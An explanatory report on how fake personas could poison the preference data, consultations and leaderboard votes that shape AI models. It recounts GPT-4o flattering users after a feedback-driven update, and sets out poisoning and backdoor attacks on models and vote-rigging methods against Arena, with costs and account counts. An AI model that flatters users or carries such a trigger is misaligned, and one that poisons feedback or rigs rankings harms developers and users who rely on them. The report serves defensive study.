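# Protecting collective preference data for steering AI models from mass fake personas

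## What is collective preference data, and how could fake people corrupt it?

Collective preference data records what many people say they want from an AI model. It includes ratings of the model's answers, votes, statements about how it should behave, and proposed rules. Developers use this data to shape a model after its first training on large amounts of text, when it can already write fluently but does not yet answer as they intend. This later stage covers facts and skills, but also questions such as how blunt a chatbot should be with someone in distress or how it should handle a political argument. Developers have begun to ask users and the public about questions of this second kind.

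Collective preference data is gathered online, where each account counts as one person. Someone who runs five hundred accounts can pass for five hundred people, and a language model can now give each account its own biography, opinions and writing style. How far these fake people could steer a model depends on how their input reaches it. The main routes are feedback on answers, public-input processes that a developer runs, and rules that a community writes for its own model.

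### Feedback on answers

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the change to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, which the company had added as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI believed that the update's changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. It began to withdraw the update on April 28.

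This was not an attack, and several changes went in at once, so it is uncertain how much of the effect came from the clicks. But the episode shows how users' clicks could change the way a model behaves. Less obviously, user feedback can also affect the decision to release a model. Before a launch, OpenAI tries a new model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers, and how much they use it. In this case the results looked good, and OpenAI launched the model even though expert testers had said it felt slightly off. Fake users could in principle influence both the training and the decision to release.

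People cannot rate every answer a model might give, so developers often train a reward model, a second neural network that predicts what people would prefer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which people see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The developer trains the reward model on these choices so that it can score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that score highly.

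The fitting usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, write out. If *R* is the reward that an answer receives, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Training sets the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 60 choose A. The best fit scores A higher than B by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If an operator then adds 30 fake accounts that all choose B, the count becomes 60 to 70, the gap becomes ln(60/70), or about −0.15, and the reward model scores B higher. With a real network, the effect can also spread to answers that no one has rated, because the network scores them by the features they share with rated ones.

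Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on comparisons, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A related method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, uses judgments of single answers, such as a thumbs-up. A fake judgment enters the dataset the same way under all of these methods.

### Public-input processes

A person's sentence can also end up in the written principles that guide training. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275, and the researchers kept the statements that drew support across opinion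 groups, up to a total of 95 ideas. They then reworded each one as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Such a list is called a constitution, and the training method, developed by the AI company Anthropic, is called Constitutional AI. A language model revises its draft answers to fit the principles. Another model, the feedback model, then receives a prompt, two answers and some of the principles, and its preference between the answers becomes a training example for a reward model. The rest of the training proceeds as usual. A sentence in the constitution can affect every comparison for which the feedback model receives it, whereas a click supplies only one judgment. A fake crowd could therefore influence many comparisons by getting one sentence through the vote, without rating any answers.

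Developers have since changed how they use written principles. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains its reasons. Its model Claude uses the document to produce practice conversations and to rank possible responses. The outside feedback Anthropic described for this document came from experts. OpenAI has tried putting more people between the public's input and the model. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers, and researchers and AI models turned the rankings into proposed changes to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals and set others aside. To change the Model Spec, fake participants would have had to lead to proposals that these reviewers accepted without realizing the participants were fake.

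### Community-written rules

The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with Anthropic on the US experiment, later built a tool that lets any group write a constitution. The organization's *Community Models* describes how members propose principles, vote on one another's proposals, and keep those with high support in every opinion group. One group that used the tool was the Second Life Project, a community of people returning from long prison terms. Its members wanted a model that would always put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer, because a conversation with the wrong person can put someone on parole at risk.

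Here the model applies the rules when it answers. It analyzes each question against the constitution, drafts a response, checks the draft against the principles, and revises it before the user sees it. This requires no retraining, so a planted rule could work as soon as the group adopted it. The damage would be limited to that community's model, and deleting the rule would undo it, provided somebody noticed. But a community may have only a few dozen voters, so a handful of fake accounts could strongly influence the result.

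### Sybils, social graphs and attack edges

Security researchers use the term "Sybil" for one of several accounts that a single operator runs as if each belonged to a different person. A Sybil whose profile, messages and votes are produced by a language model is an AI-run persona.

One family of defenses starts from a social graph, a network whose nodes are accounts and whose edges are relationships such as friendship or vouching. Suppose a community is voting on a rule for its model. Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Ema are real people, and each has vouched for several of the others. One operator runs three more accounts, "Finn", "Gita" and "Hugo", and has made them all vouch for one another. Ema vouched for "Finn" after a pleasant chat. The five real people's accounts form the honest region of the graph, and the operator's three form the Sybil region. The edge between Ema and "Finn" is an attack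 edge, meaning one that connects an honest account to a Sybil.

If the real people favor the rule by three to two, the three Sybils can defeat it by five to three. The vote count doesn't show which voters are Sybils. The graph provides a little more information because a real person must accept each new attack edge, whereas the operator can create a hundred more Sybils and link them to one another at will. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (Mohaisen and Kim, 2013), a survey of the field, notes that social-graph defenses can identify Sybils only if the attacker controls few attack edges.

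### Why accounts cannot prove themselves distinct

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that it is practically impossible to test whether each account in a large system belongs to a different person unless a central authority vouches for identities. The paper concerns peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store data or do work for one another. Such a network may keep copies of a file on several machines for safety, but the copies protect nothing if those machines are really one machine under different names.

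Douceur distinguishes entities, the actual participants, from identities, the names they present. A participant can check an identity by consulting a trusted agency, running a test, or relying on the word of others. Without a trusted agency, only the other two methods are left.

A test can show that two identities are distinct only if it requires something that one entity could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time allowed for one. The weakest honest participant must still be able to pass, so an attacker with 500 times that participant's resources can present 500 identities. The checker must also test all identities at the same time, because an attacker could otherwise use the same machine to pass each test in turn and present an unlimited number of identities.

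Relying on others to vouch for new identities works no better. Suppose a system accepts any identity that *q* accepted identities vouch for. An attacker who has obtained *q* accepted identities, through accomplices or large resources, can use them to vouch for as many new ones as they like. If honest participants run their checks at different times, even an attacker with the weakest machine can show a different name to each group of *q* participants, pass each group's test in turn, and collect one identity per group. With 1,000 honest participants and *q* = 10, the attacker would get 100 identities.

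A system could avoid these results only if participants had nearly identical resources, everyone checked everyone else at the same time, and each participant needed more people to vouch for them than there were attackers in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for large networks. They look no more realistic for a public vote on an AI model, where people join over days or weeks and some use old phones, while an attacker may use a data center.

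An AI developer is itself a central party and could demand proof of identity, so the paper's argument doesn't rule out protection. It does establish that someone has to do the vouching, and a system may depend on an authority without its designers giving this much thought. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the body that allocates addresses. A chatbot company that allows one account per phone number relies on phone companies in much the same way. The formal model also leaves out direct links between participants, on the ground that a physical link already provides a kind of identification. Friendships formed offline arguably bring in similar outside information. Social-graph defenses use this information by examining how the two regions connect, rather than merely counting vouchers.

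### Real people who resemble Sybils

Whether an account is a Sybil depends on who runs it and how many other accounts that operator runs, not on its writing style or opinions. Someone with a single account who drafts a comment with a chatbot, perhaps because they write poorly in the language of the consultation, is not a Sybil. A filter for AI-written text would remove that person's view without revealing how many accounts anyone runs.

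Organized groups raise a different problem. If a union asks 400 members to support the same rule and they do, 400 people have voted. The consultation's organizers may have a separate concern about representation if they think the union has too much weight. But a detector could mistake the members for a Sybil crowd because their votes arrive together and agree. People can also sound alike without coordinating. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements partly because they thought some participants had probably submitted the same idea without seeing the earlier versions.

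Careless raters are real people who click without reading, and their errors tend to scatter. Poisoned feedback, meaning ratings or comparisons submitted to push a model towards the attacker's aim, skews the data in one direction. Ordinary quality controls work reasonably well on carelessness. In the US experiment, participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense, but an AI-run persona would easily meet that requirement.

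Poisoned feedback can also come from real people's accounts. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker might pay hired raters, or infect a user's device with software that submits choices on the user's behalf. Verifying that every account belongs to a different person would not stop either attack.

### No answer key

When people label facts, a developer can include questions with known answers and drop the raters who fail them. Preferences can't be checked this way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) draws a related contrast between mathematics, which has objective criteria of success, and the many situations where there is no single answer that everyone considers morally correct. Wu and colleagues argue that even people who inspect preference data by hand cannot reliably identify poisoned comparisons, because a strange choice may be someone's sincere preference.

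OpenAI's consultation illustrates the difficulty. Its participants agreed about 80% of the time with an AI model that ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and OpenAI drew its proposed changes from the disagreements. A fake crowd's rankings would be among those disagreements too, but discarding every ranking that departed from the Spec would also have removed the feedback OpenAI had asked the public for.

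Standard training does not protect against fake comparisons either. Conitzer and colleagues note that the usual methods assume that everyone's choices are noisy evidence of a single true reward. Under that assumption, a block of fake comparisons also counts as evidence of that reward.

An attacker who needs *N* fake inputs accepted, pays *c* for each attempt, and gets a share *s* of them through the checks will therefore spend roughly *Nc*/*s*. With made-up figures of 300 inputs, $2 per attempt and a share of one half, the attack costs $1,200. A check that lets through only one attempt in twenty raises the cost to $12,000.

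The number of fake inputs an attacker needs depends on how many people take part, which is often far fewer than the number affected. Mohaisen and Kim observe that only about 1% of users in recommendation systems vote on even a very popular item, so an attacker has to outnumber only that 1%. Reward models can be even more fragile. In one test, Wu and colleagues achieved a success rate close to 100% by altering 0.3% of the comparisons. Each input may require an account, a phone number or an attack edge, but an attacker needs fewer of these when one persona votes many times. The share of fake inputs that gets through is the least stable of the three factors, because a defender who catches one Sybil and can trace its links may remove the rest at once.

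## How few fake raters does it take to change a model or its ranking?

Researchers have estimated how many fake inputs an attacker needs by poisoning small models and by adding fake votes to copies of a public leaderboard's records. Their estimates range from about a hundred ratings to thousands of votes, depending on what the attacker wants to change. None of these experiments added fake ratings to a commercial chatbot's feedback or fake votes to the live leaderboard.

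### Teaching a model a falsehood with upvotes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who, like an ordinary user, can only type prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The attacker can't write the model's answers, so to get a false statement into the training data, they have to make the model produce it and then approve it.

The researchers, most of them at MIT, did this by having the model choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvoting the false statement and downvoting the true one. Training makes upvoted answers more likely, so the model has to give the false answer some of the time for the attacker to have anything to upvote. If it already gave that answer every time, the upvotes would change little. The attack works only if the change carries over to ordinary questions, in which nobody has suggested the false statement.

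The team mixed this poisoned feedback with ordinary feedback from a public dataset and used the mix to train Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They checked the results on another model of about the same size. Most tests used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a training method that learns from judgments of single answers.

One test concerned an invented animal called a wag. In the training set, 10% of the 2,000 examples were poisoned. Before training, the model chose the false claim that wags exist over the true one 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the poisoned prompts also contained the question "What is a wag?". With only two options, guessing would produce about 50%, so the weaker version removed the model's preference for the true claim without making it favor the false one. The model's score on a short test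 of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

Fake financial news was easier to plant. With the same mix of data, the model chose the false headline 80.7% of the time. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, it still chose it 73% of the time. However, the model had already chosen the false headline 34% of the time before the attack, so these 100 examples roughly doubled the error rate.

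### Where the attack was weak

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. When the researchers asked open-ended questions about the invented animal or the news, most of the effect disappeared. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model still answered as it had before. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, false content appeared in 16% of answers.

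Insecure code was an exception. The attacker tried to make the model write programs that don't check a server's identity, which can let someone intercept the data. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended coding tasks had this flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write such code, so the poisoning only had to make it do so more often, whereas teaching it a new fact meant overriding its earlier training.

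If they are right, the code result may be the better guide to preference data. Flattery, bluntness and political slant are also habits a model can already produce, so an attacker would only have to make one of them more common. The experiments did not test this, but the GPT-4o update of April 2025 gives some indirect support. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the model's shift towards agreeable answers, though that feedback presumably came from real people who liked what they read.

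The training method also made a large difference. Under direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers, the model chose the false claim about 11% of the time and produced it in 5% of open-ended answers. The paper calls these effects comparable to the earlier 51% and 65%, but they are much smaller. They still suggest that more than one training method is vulnerable.

The researchers had no access to a commercial company's training process, but when they asked GPT-5, then a leading model, to make the random choice, it gave the false statement 43% of the time. An attacker could therefore get a stronger model to produce the text, but nobody knows whether its developer's training would have taught the model to repeat it. A developer could also discard ratings of answers that the prompt had dictated. This would stop the attack as published, though perhaps not a subtler version.

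### User feedback in deployed models

Commercial developers train on clicks, as the GPT-4o update showed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the update relied too much on short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI began releasing the update on a Thursday and finished on Friday. It watched early usage over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted for days even though users could notice the change in the model's manner in almost any conversation. A false claim about one company, or a slant on one political question, would be visible only to people who asked about it and could last much longer.

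OpenAI also said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when users seemed to like the model. It would test specifically for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing by experts. These steps could catch a broad change in a model's character, whatever its cause, but they do not check whether the people rating the model are real.

### Why the number can matter more than the share

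In the fake-news test, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the training set contained, and adding clean examples did little to reduce it. Hillel and colleagues hypothesize that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while the clean ones concern other matters and hardly push back. For example, rating a recipe or a cover letter does nothing to correct a lie about the stock market.

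Honest ratings make an attack harder when they cover the same answers the attacker is targeting. If 100 people compare answers A and B and prefer A by 60 to 40, 21 fake votes for B are enough to reverse the result. If 1,000 people split in the same proportion, the attacker needs 201. An attacker with few accounts therefore does best on subjects that few others rate.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of attack in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and hid documents in the training text that taught the model to write gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues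 saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

The figure of 250 can't be read as a number of raters, because the attacker in these experiments wrote the poisoned text, whereas a rater can only judge what a model has written. A secret trigger is also an extreme case of a subject that honest data never touches. In a related test, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Still, the experiments make it doubtful that a model is safe simply because its developer has a lot of data.

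Earlier work measured the size of attacks on reward models as a share of the data. Wu and colleagues let an attacker flip recorded choices so that the reward model would favor or disfavor particular answers. On safety data for a language model, flipping 0.3% of choices produced a success rate near 100%. In their other domains, which included simulated robots and product recommendations, many attacks needed to flip between 1% and 10% to match that rate, and some did not reach it.

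The effect of an attack depends heavily on which choices the attacker flips. Wu and colleagues tested two ways to select them: calculating how each flip would alter the trained model, and picking the comparisons most similar to the target. Picking by similarity was often as good, and occasionally much better. Both methods let the attacker select from existing data. Someone who runs fake accounts on a rating platform usually has to judge whatever pairs the platform presents, and most of these may have nothing to do with the target. Chatbot users write their own prompts, so they have more control over what they rate.

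Flipping a choice also does more damage than adding one, because it removes an honest judgment as well as supplying a fake one. In the 60-to-40 example, it takes ten flipped choices or twenty added votes to produce a tie. Sybils can normally only add votes, so the 0.3% figure is probably too low for a Sybil attack, perhaps by a factor of two for this reason alone. But defenses designed for other kinds of poisoning did not help much. In the safety data, the attack remained nearly 100% effective after Wu and colleagues applied them, which is one reason to look for aggregation rules that limit what any minority can do.

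### From ratings to accounts

Hillel and colleagues describe their attacker as a single user, which assumes that one person can submit as many ratings as they like. If a developer instead counts at most *m* ratings from each account, an attacker who needs *N* counted ratings needs *N*/*m* accounts, rounded up. With a limit of one rating per account, the 100 poisoned examples in the fake-news test would take 100 accounts, and the run with 5,000 poisoned examples would take 5,000. With a limit of twenty, they would take 5 and 250 accounts.

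Developers may not train on every rating they receive. If a company collects a million ratings and trains on a random sample of about 10,000, an attacker would have to supply about 1% of the collection, or 10,000 ratings, to get 100 poisoned ratings into the sample. At 20 ratings per account, that would take 500 accounts, instead of the 5 needed if the company trained on every rating. Random sampling thus restores some of the protection of a large honest crowd, even if the model responds only to the number of poisoned examples it sees.

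Selecting ratings by subject can have the opposite effect. A company that wants to improve its model's answers about elections might keep all the feedback on that subject, including nearly everything an attacker has submitted. Outsiders who don't know a company's caps and selection rules can't use the experimental counts to reliably estimate how many fake accounts it would take to influence its chatbot.

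### How votes become a ranking

Votes can also influence models without being used to train them. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one before the site reveals their names. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue. According to Arena's *FAQ*, companies test unreleased models there under codenames, and users' feedback can influence which ones go forward. In February 2026, Arena released Max, a service that uses more than 5 million votes to choose which model answers each prompt. Fake votes could in principle affect which model a company releases and which one answers a person's prompt.

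Arena's scores resemble the Elo ratings of chess players. If models A and B have scores *S*<sub>A</sub> and *S*<sub>B</sub>, the expected probability that A wins a vote is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(S_B - S_A)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of votes, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%. In the original Elo system, each result changes only the scores of the two players involved. Chatbot Arena started with this method and later switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used in reward models and fits all the scores together.

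Because the scores are fitted together, a vote between two models can change a third model's score. Suppose model T has faced only model A, and they have won 50 votes each, so their scores are equal. A has also faced B and lost by 40 votes to 60, which puts both A and T about 70 points below B. An attacker then adds 30 votes for A over B. A now leads B by 70 votes to 60, which puts both A and T about 27 points above B, even though the attacker cast no votes on T. On the real leaderboard, T would have faced many models, including B, so the effect of each vote would be much smaller.

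Fake raters can also help T in a simpler, indirect way, by voting against the model ranked just above it. T's rank depends on the models around it, so these votes help even when T is not in the contest.

Small changes in the votes can alter a ranking because the leading models often have similar scores. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the votes whose removal would change a ranking most. On Chatbot Arena data, dropping 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, was enough to change which model came first. This tested the ranking's stability rather than an attack, since an outsider can't delete other people's votes. But a lead that depends on so few votes could also be overturned by adding a few well-placed ones. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert judges and carefully written prompts, were more stable.

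### How many votes move a model

Arena's main defense against partisan voting is that voters don't know which models they are judging. A team from Google, several US universities and ETH Zurich tested this defense in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). They collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers to recognize each model by the words it used. For most models, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time on suitable prompts. A company that wanted to promote its own model could identify it even more easily by recording everything the model wrote and looking for a match.

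The team then simulated an attacker using Chatbot Arena's historical votes. The attacker voted only when the target model seemed to be present, so it submitted far more prompts than votes.

| Change in the target's rank | Votes cast | Prompts submitted |
|---|---:|---:|
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

With 129 models paired at random, any one model appears in about one contest in 65, which accounts for the gap between the two columns. To cast the 696 votes, the attacker would need seven accounts if the site limited each account to 100 votes but allowed unlimited prompts, and 450 if it limited each account to 100 prompts.

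Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, reduced this waste by also voting in contests without the target. Their attacker tried to identify both models and chose whichever vote would help the target most. Using about 1.7 million historical votes, they found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank. With 20,000 new votes, targets rose by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in contests that included the target. Even when the target never appeared, it gained five or six places.

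Min and colleagues count every contest the attacker takes part in as a vote, which corresponds to a submitted prompt in the other study. Their hundreds of votes should therefore be compared with the tens of thousands in the right-hand column of the table, which is a large improvement for the attacker. However, their targets were mostly mid-ranked models, starting around 92nd place, and in the main simulation the attacker knew every model's name. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where a classifier had to guess the names, the average gain was three to five places.

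New models are probably the most exposed to fake votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, allows a model onto the leaderboard once its rating is stable, after at least 1,000 votes. If a new model has won 500 of its 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, and the opponents' scores stay fixed, 50 fake wins raise its score by about 17 points. For a model that has won 25,000 of 50,000 votes, the same 50 wins add about a third of a point. Arena also shows new and leading models more often than others, so an attacker would wait less time for the target to appear. Later honest votes would shrink the advantage, but perhaps only after the launch had stopped drawing attention.

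### Filtering votes and raising their cost

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* also sets out what such an attack costs. Here *N* is the number of actions, *m* is the number each account may take, and the three values of *c* are the prices of an account, an action and the classifier:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{classifier}}$$

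Without protection, an attacker needs only one account and actions cost almost nothing, so the main expense is the classifier, which the team estimated at $440. Requiring a login tied to a phone number or an existing online account raises the price of each account, and a rate limit lowers *m*. A puzzle that separates people from bots raises the price of each action.

The team also considered rejecting prompts that someone had used before. They estimated that an attacker would then spend about $2.20 on each new prompt and its classifier, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts. Results from Min and colleagues cast doubt on this estimate. They trained one classifier on thousands of prompts, and it also worked on prompts outside its training data. On answers to new prompts from the real site, it recognized each of three models in 22 to 30 out of 30 cases. An attacker with such a classifier would not need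 to pay for a new one for each prompt.

A site can also look for accounts that vote strangely. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* compares each account's votes with the choices of ordinary users. This catches an attacker who votes at random whenever the target model is absent, but not one who votes in those contests for whichever model the public ranking places higher. The site could publish slightly altered scores and look for accounts that follow the alterations, but this would make the public ranking less accurate.

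Tests of this kind need a fair number of votes from each account, but an operator with many Sybils can spread the votes so that each account casts only a few. Min and colleagues therefore tried judging votes individually, discarding any vote for a model that earlier results had given only a small chance of winning. In the strictest version, which discarded votes against any model with more than a 70% chance of winning, the attacker still gained six or seven places instead of nine or ten. This filter would also discard honest votes for models expected to lose.

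Disagreement between voters also does little to identify bad votes. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that careless and hostile votes are hard to detect afterwards, and that even carefully recruited raters often disagreed about subjective questions.

Chatbot Arena worked with the Google and university team on its defenses. It already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and it began adding logins and the reCAPTCHA test. In a note to the January 2025 paper, the platform said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

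Arena's public documents from 2026 cover scoring in much more detail than fraud. The April policy covers eligibility and how models are paired, and notes that Arena has published its ranking code and some of its data. Outsiders can use these to check the results, but attackers can also use them to test an attack in advance. The policy does not describe a filter for fake votes, and Arena invites users in its FAQ to vote as often as they like. Arena may have good reasons to keep its filters private, so the lack of a description is weak evidence about how strong they are.

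Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that the company checks its votes for bias. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between two models. It found that these voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using, and it corrected the scores for both biases. Such corrections work because many honest people share the same bias. They would not remove the effect of a group of Sybils that backed one model wherever it appeared. In June Arena added a leaderboard for AI agents that also uses behavior, such as whether people download a file or ask the model to try again. An attacker would have to fake this behavior as well as votes, although a language model could probably perform many of these actions.

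Once someone finds the fake votes, a leaderboard operator can recover easily by leaving them out and recalculating the scores. In July 2026 Arena recalculated one model's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onward. But a developer that has trained a model on poisoned ratings has to retrain it or go back to an earlier version, and will lose any useful changes made at the same time.

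## How exposed are public consultations and community-written rules for AI models?

The published accounts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's public consultations report no fake crowds, but those consultations were small and little known outside the field. Governments have consulted the public online for much longer, on questions worth a lot of money to particular industries, and some of their consultations have attracted fake crowds.

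### Fake crowds in government consultations

In October 2023 the UK government opened an eight-week consultation on its plans to restrict tobacco and vaping. The consultation received 118,756 responses. According to the government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the health department judged that 90,835 of them, or 76%, came from bots and left these out of its analysis.

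Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath obtained more details through a freedom-of-information request and published them in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls their paper the first peer-reviewed evidence of such interference on a large scale.

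Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news report on the paper, says that all but two of the bots answered only three questions, and that over 99.9% of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. None wrote a comment. If the department had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but 79.6% of the responses it kept supported them.

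The attack was far larger than it needed to be. If all 27,921 remaining respondents answered the question, and everyone who didn't support the restrictions opposed them, supporters led by about 16,500. Less than a fifth of the bots could then have produced a false majority. A campaign of that size, spread over eight weeks, would have been harder to notice.

The department caught the bots because their data did not fit the path a person takes through the form. Many responses were also copies of one another, sent in quick succession from a small number of IP addresses, which identify internet connections. The consultation opened on October 12, and four days later the department added IP addresses to the personal information listed in its privacy notice, according to the update history of the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* (2023).

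All these clues came from crude automation. An AI-run persona that went through the form page by page and gave its own mix of answers would leave fewer. The department removed only responses it considered unambiguously automated, so subtler fakes may remain among the 27,921. Maani told the Guardian, about future campaigns, "what we can't catch, we don't know about."

Language models may have played no part in this attack. The Guardian attributed it to AI, but Bot Mutiny notes that the newspaper does not identify the technology, and a simple script can tick three boxes 90,000 times. A language model would have been more useful for filling in the form's 27 comment boxes. The department used software to group individuals' comments by wording, and at least two officials then chose a theme for each group from its typical words and some sample quotations. A few thousand varied AI-written comments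 could have appeared in the results as a separate theme.

Maani and Gilmore could not establish who sent the responses, though they thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign. The form required respondents to disclose any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did. The department summarized those respondents' views but disregarded them when it set policy. Maani and Gilmore recommend stronger bot screening and more explicit questions about conflicts of interest. More explicit questions would do little against Sybils, because their operator can deny any conflict.

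The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024) reports that an Irish department could not identify any response to its consultation as fraudulent because it had collected no identifying information. The department wanted to hear only from residents of Ireland, but it accepted respondents' word about where they lived, and a US-based lobbying group with links to the tobacco industry had publicized the consultation. People whom a firm pays to respond are not Sybils if each responds once, but without identifying data the department could not have told them apart from one person responding many times.

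### Borrowed names and an inflated counter

Impersonators can also use the names of real people. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, took public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The New York Attorney General reported in 2021 that the broadband industry was responsible for comments submitted in the names of invented and dead people. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) reports that three marketing firms involved in the campaign later paid $615,000. The Attorney General did not name the broadband companies that had hired them.

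The firms did this before chatbots could write convincing comments. They had names to use and clients with a reason to pay. A check that only compared each name with a list of real people could have passed some of these comments, because the people named existed but had not written them. Consultation organizers also need to verify that the person behind each name is taking part and has not already done so under another name.

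Public comment counts can be inflated even without fake people. Regulations.gov, the US government's website for comments on proposed rules, used to ask anyone who attached a file how many people or organizations the comment represented. The site added the answer, which could be as high as 999,999, to the public count of comments received. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) report testing this on one proposal, whose count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

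In the summer of 2026, journalists cited about 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules as a sign of public interest, but the comment site had posted 164,654. Marcum and Haddad also sampled 300 other proposals. For most, the number of comments received roughly matched the number posted, but a maintenance order for a single Airbus model showed 656,575 received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad could not prove that anyone had inflated that figure. A large gap can also arise innocently, because agencies sometimes post a single letter to represent thousands of identical ones.

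The two compared archived copies of the site's code and found that the agency running it had removed the question on September 4, 2026. The agency did not correct the old totals. Officials who read the comments on the grant rules could see how many there were, but newspaper readers had only the headline number. A consultation about an AI model could have the same weakness if the organizers let an association respond for its members and counted every member it claimed.

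### Who could take part in the AI projects

The AI projects have mostly avoided forms that anyone can fill in. For the US experiment that produced a constitution for one of Anthropic's models, Huang and colleagues recruited participants through PureSpectrum, a survey company, to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region. Screening questions removed people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends. The researchers knew each participant only by a random ID, so they depended on PureSpectrum to ensure each ID belonged to a different person.

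A closed panel provides some protection because an attacker cannot send fake personas to a public link and would need accounts with the survey company before recruitment began. However, paid panels also have fake participants. If one operator had held 50 of the places, the sample could still have appeared to match the population, because a persona can claim whatever age and income the quota requires.

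The researchers made the final decision on which statements entered the constitution. They removed irrelevant, offensive and badly phrased ones, set the cutoff, and merged statements that expressed the same idea, with three people working independently and settling disagreements by consensus. A fake crowd would have gained nothing by proposing the same rule fifty times, because the researchers merged duplicates, but its votes would have gone directly into the scores.

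OpenAI also recruited participants for its 2025 consultation on the Model Spec, all of whom had to be able to read English. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the rankings in writing. OpenAI does not describe how it checked that the participants were different people. Writing the explanations would slow down one person posing as fifty participants, but a language model could write them for all fifty in minutes.

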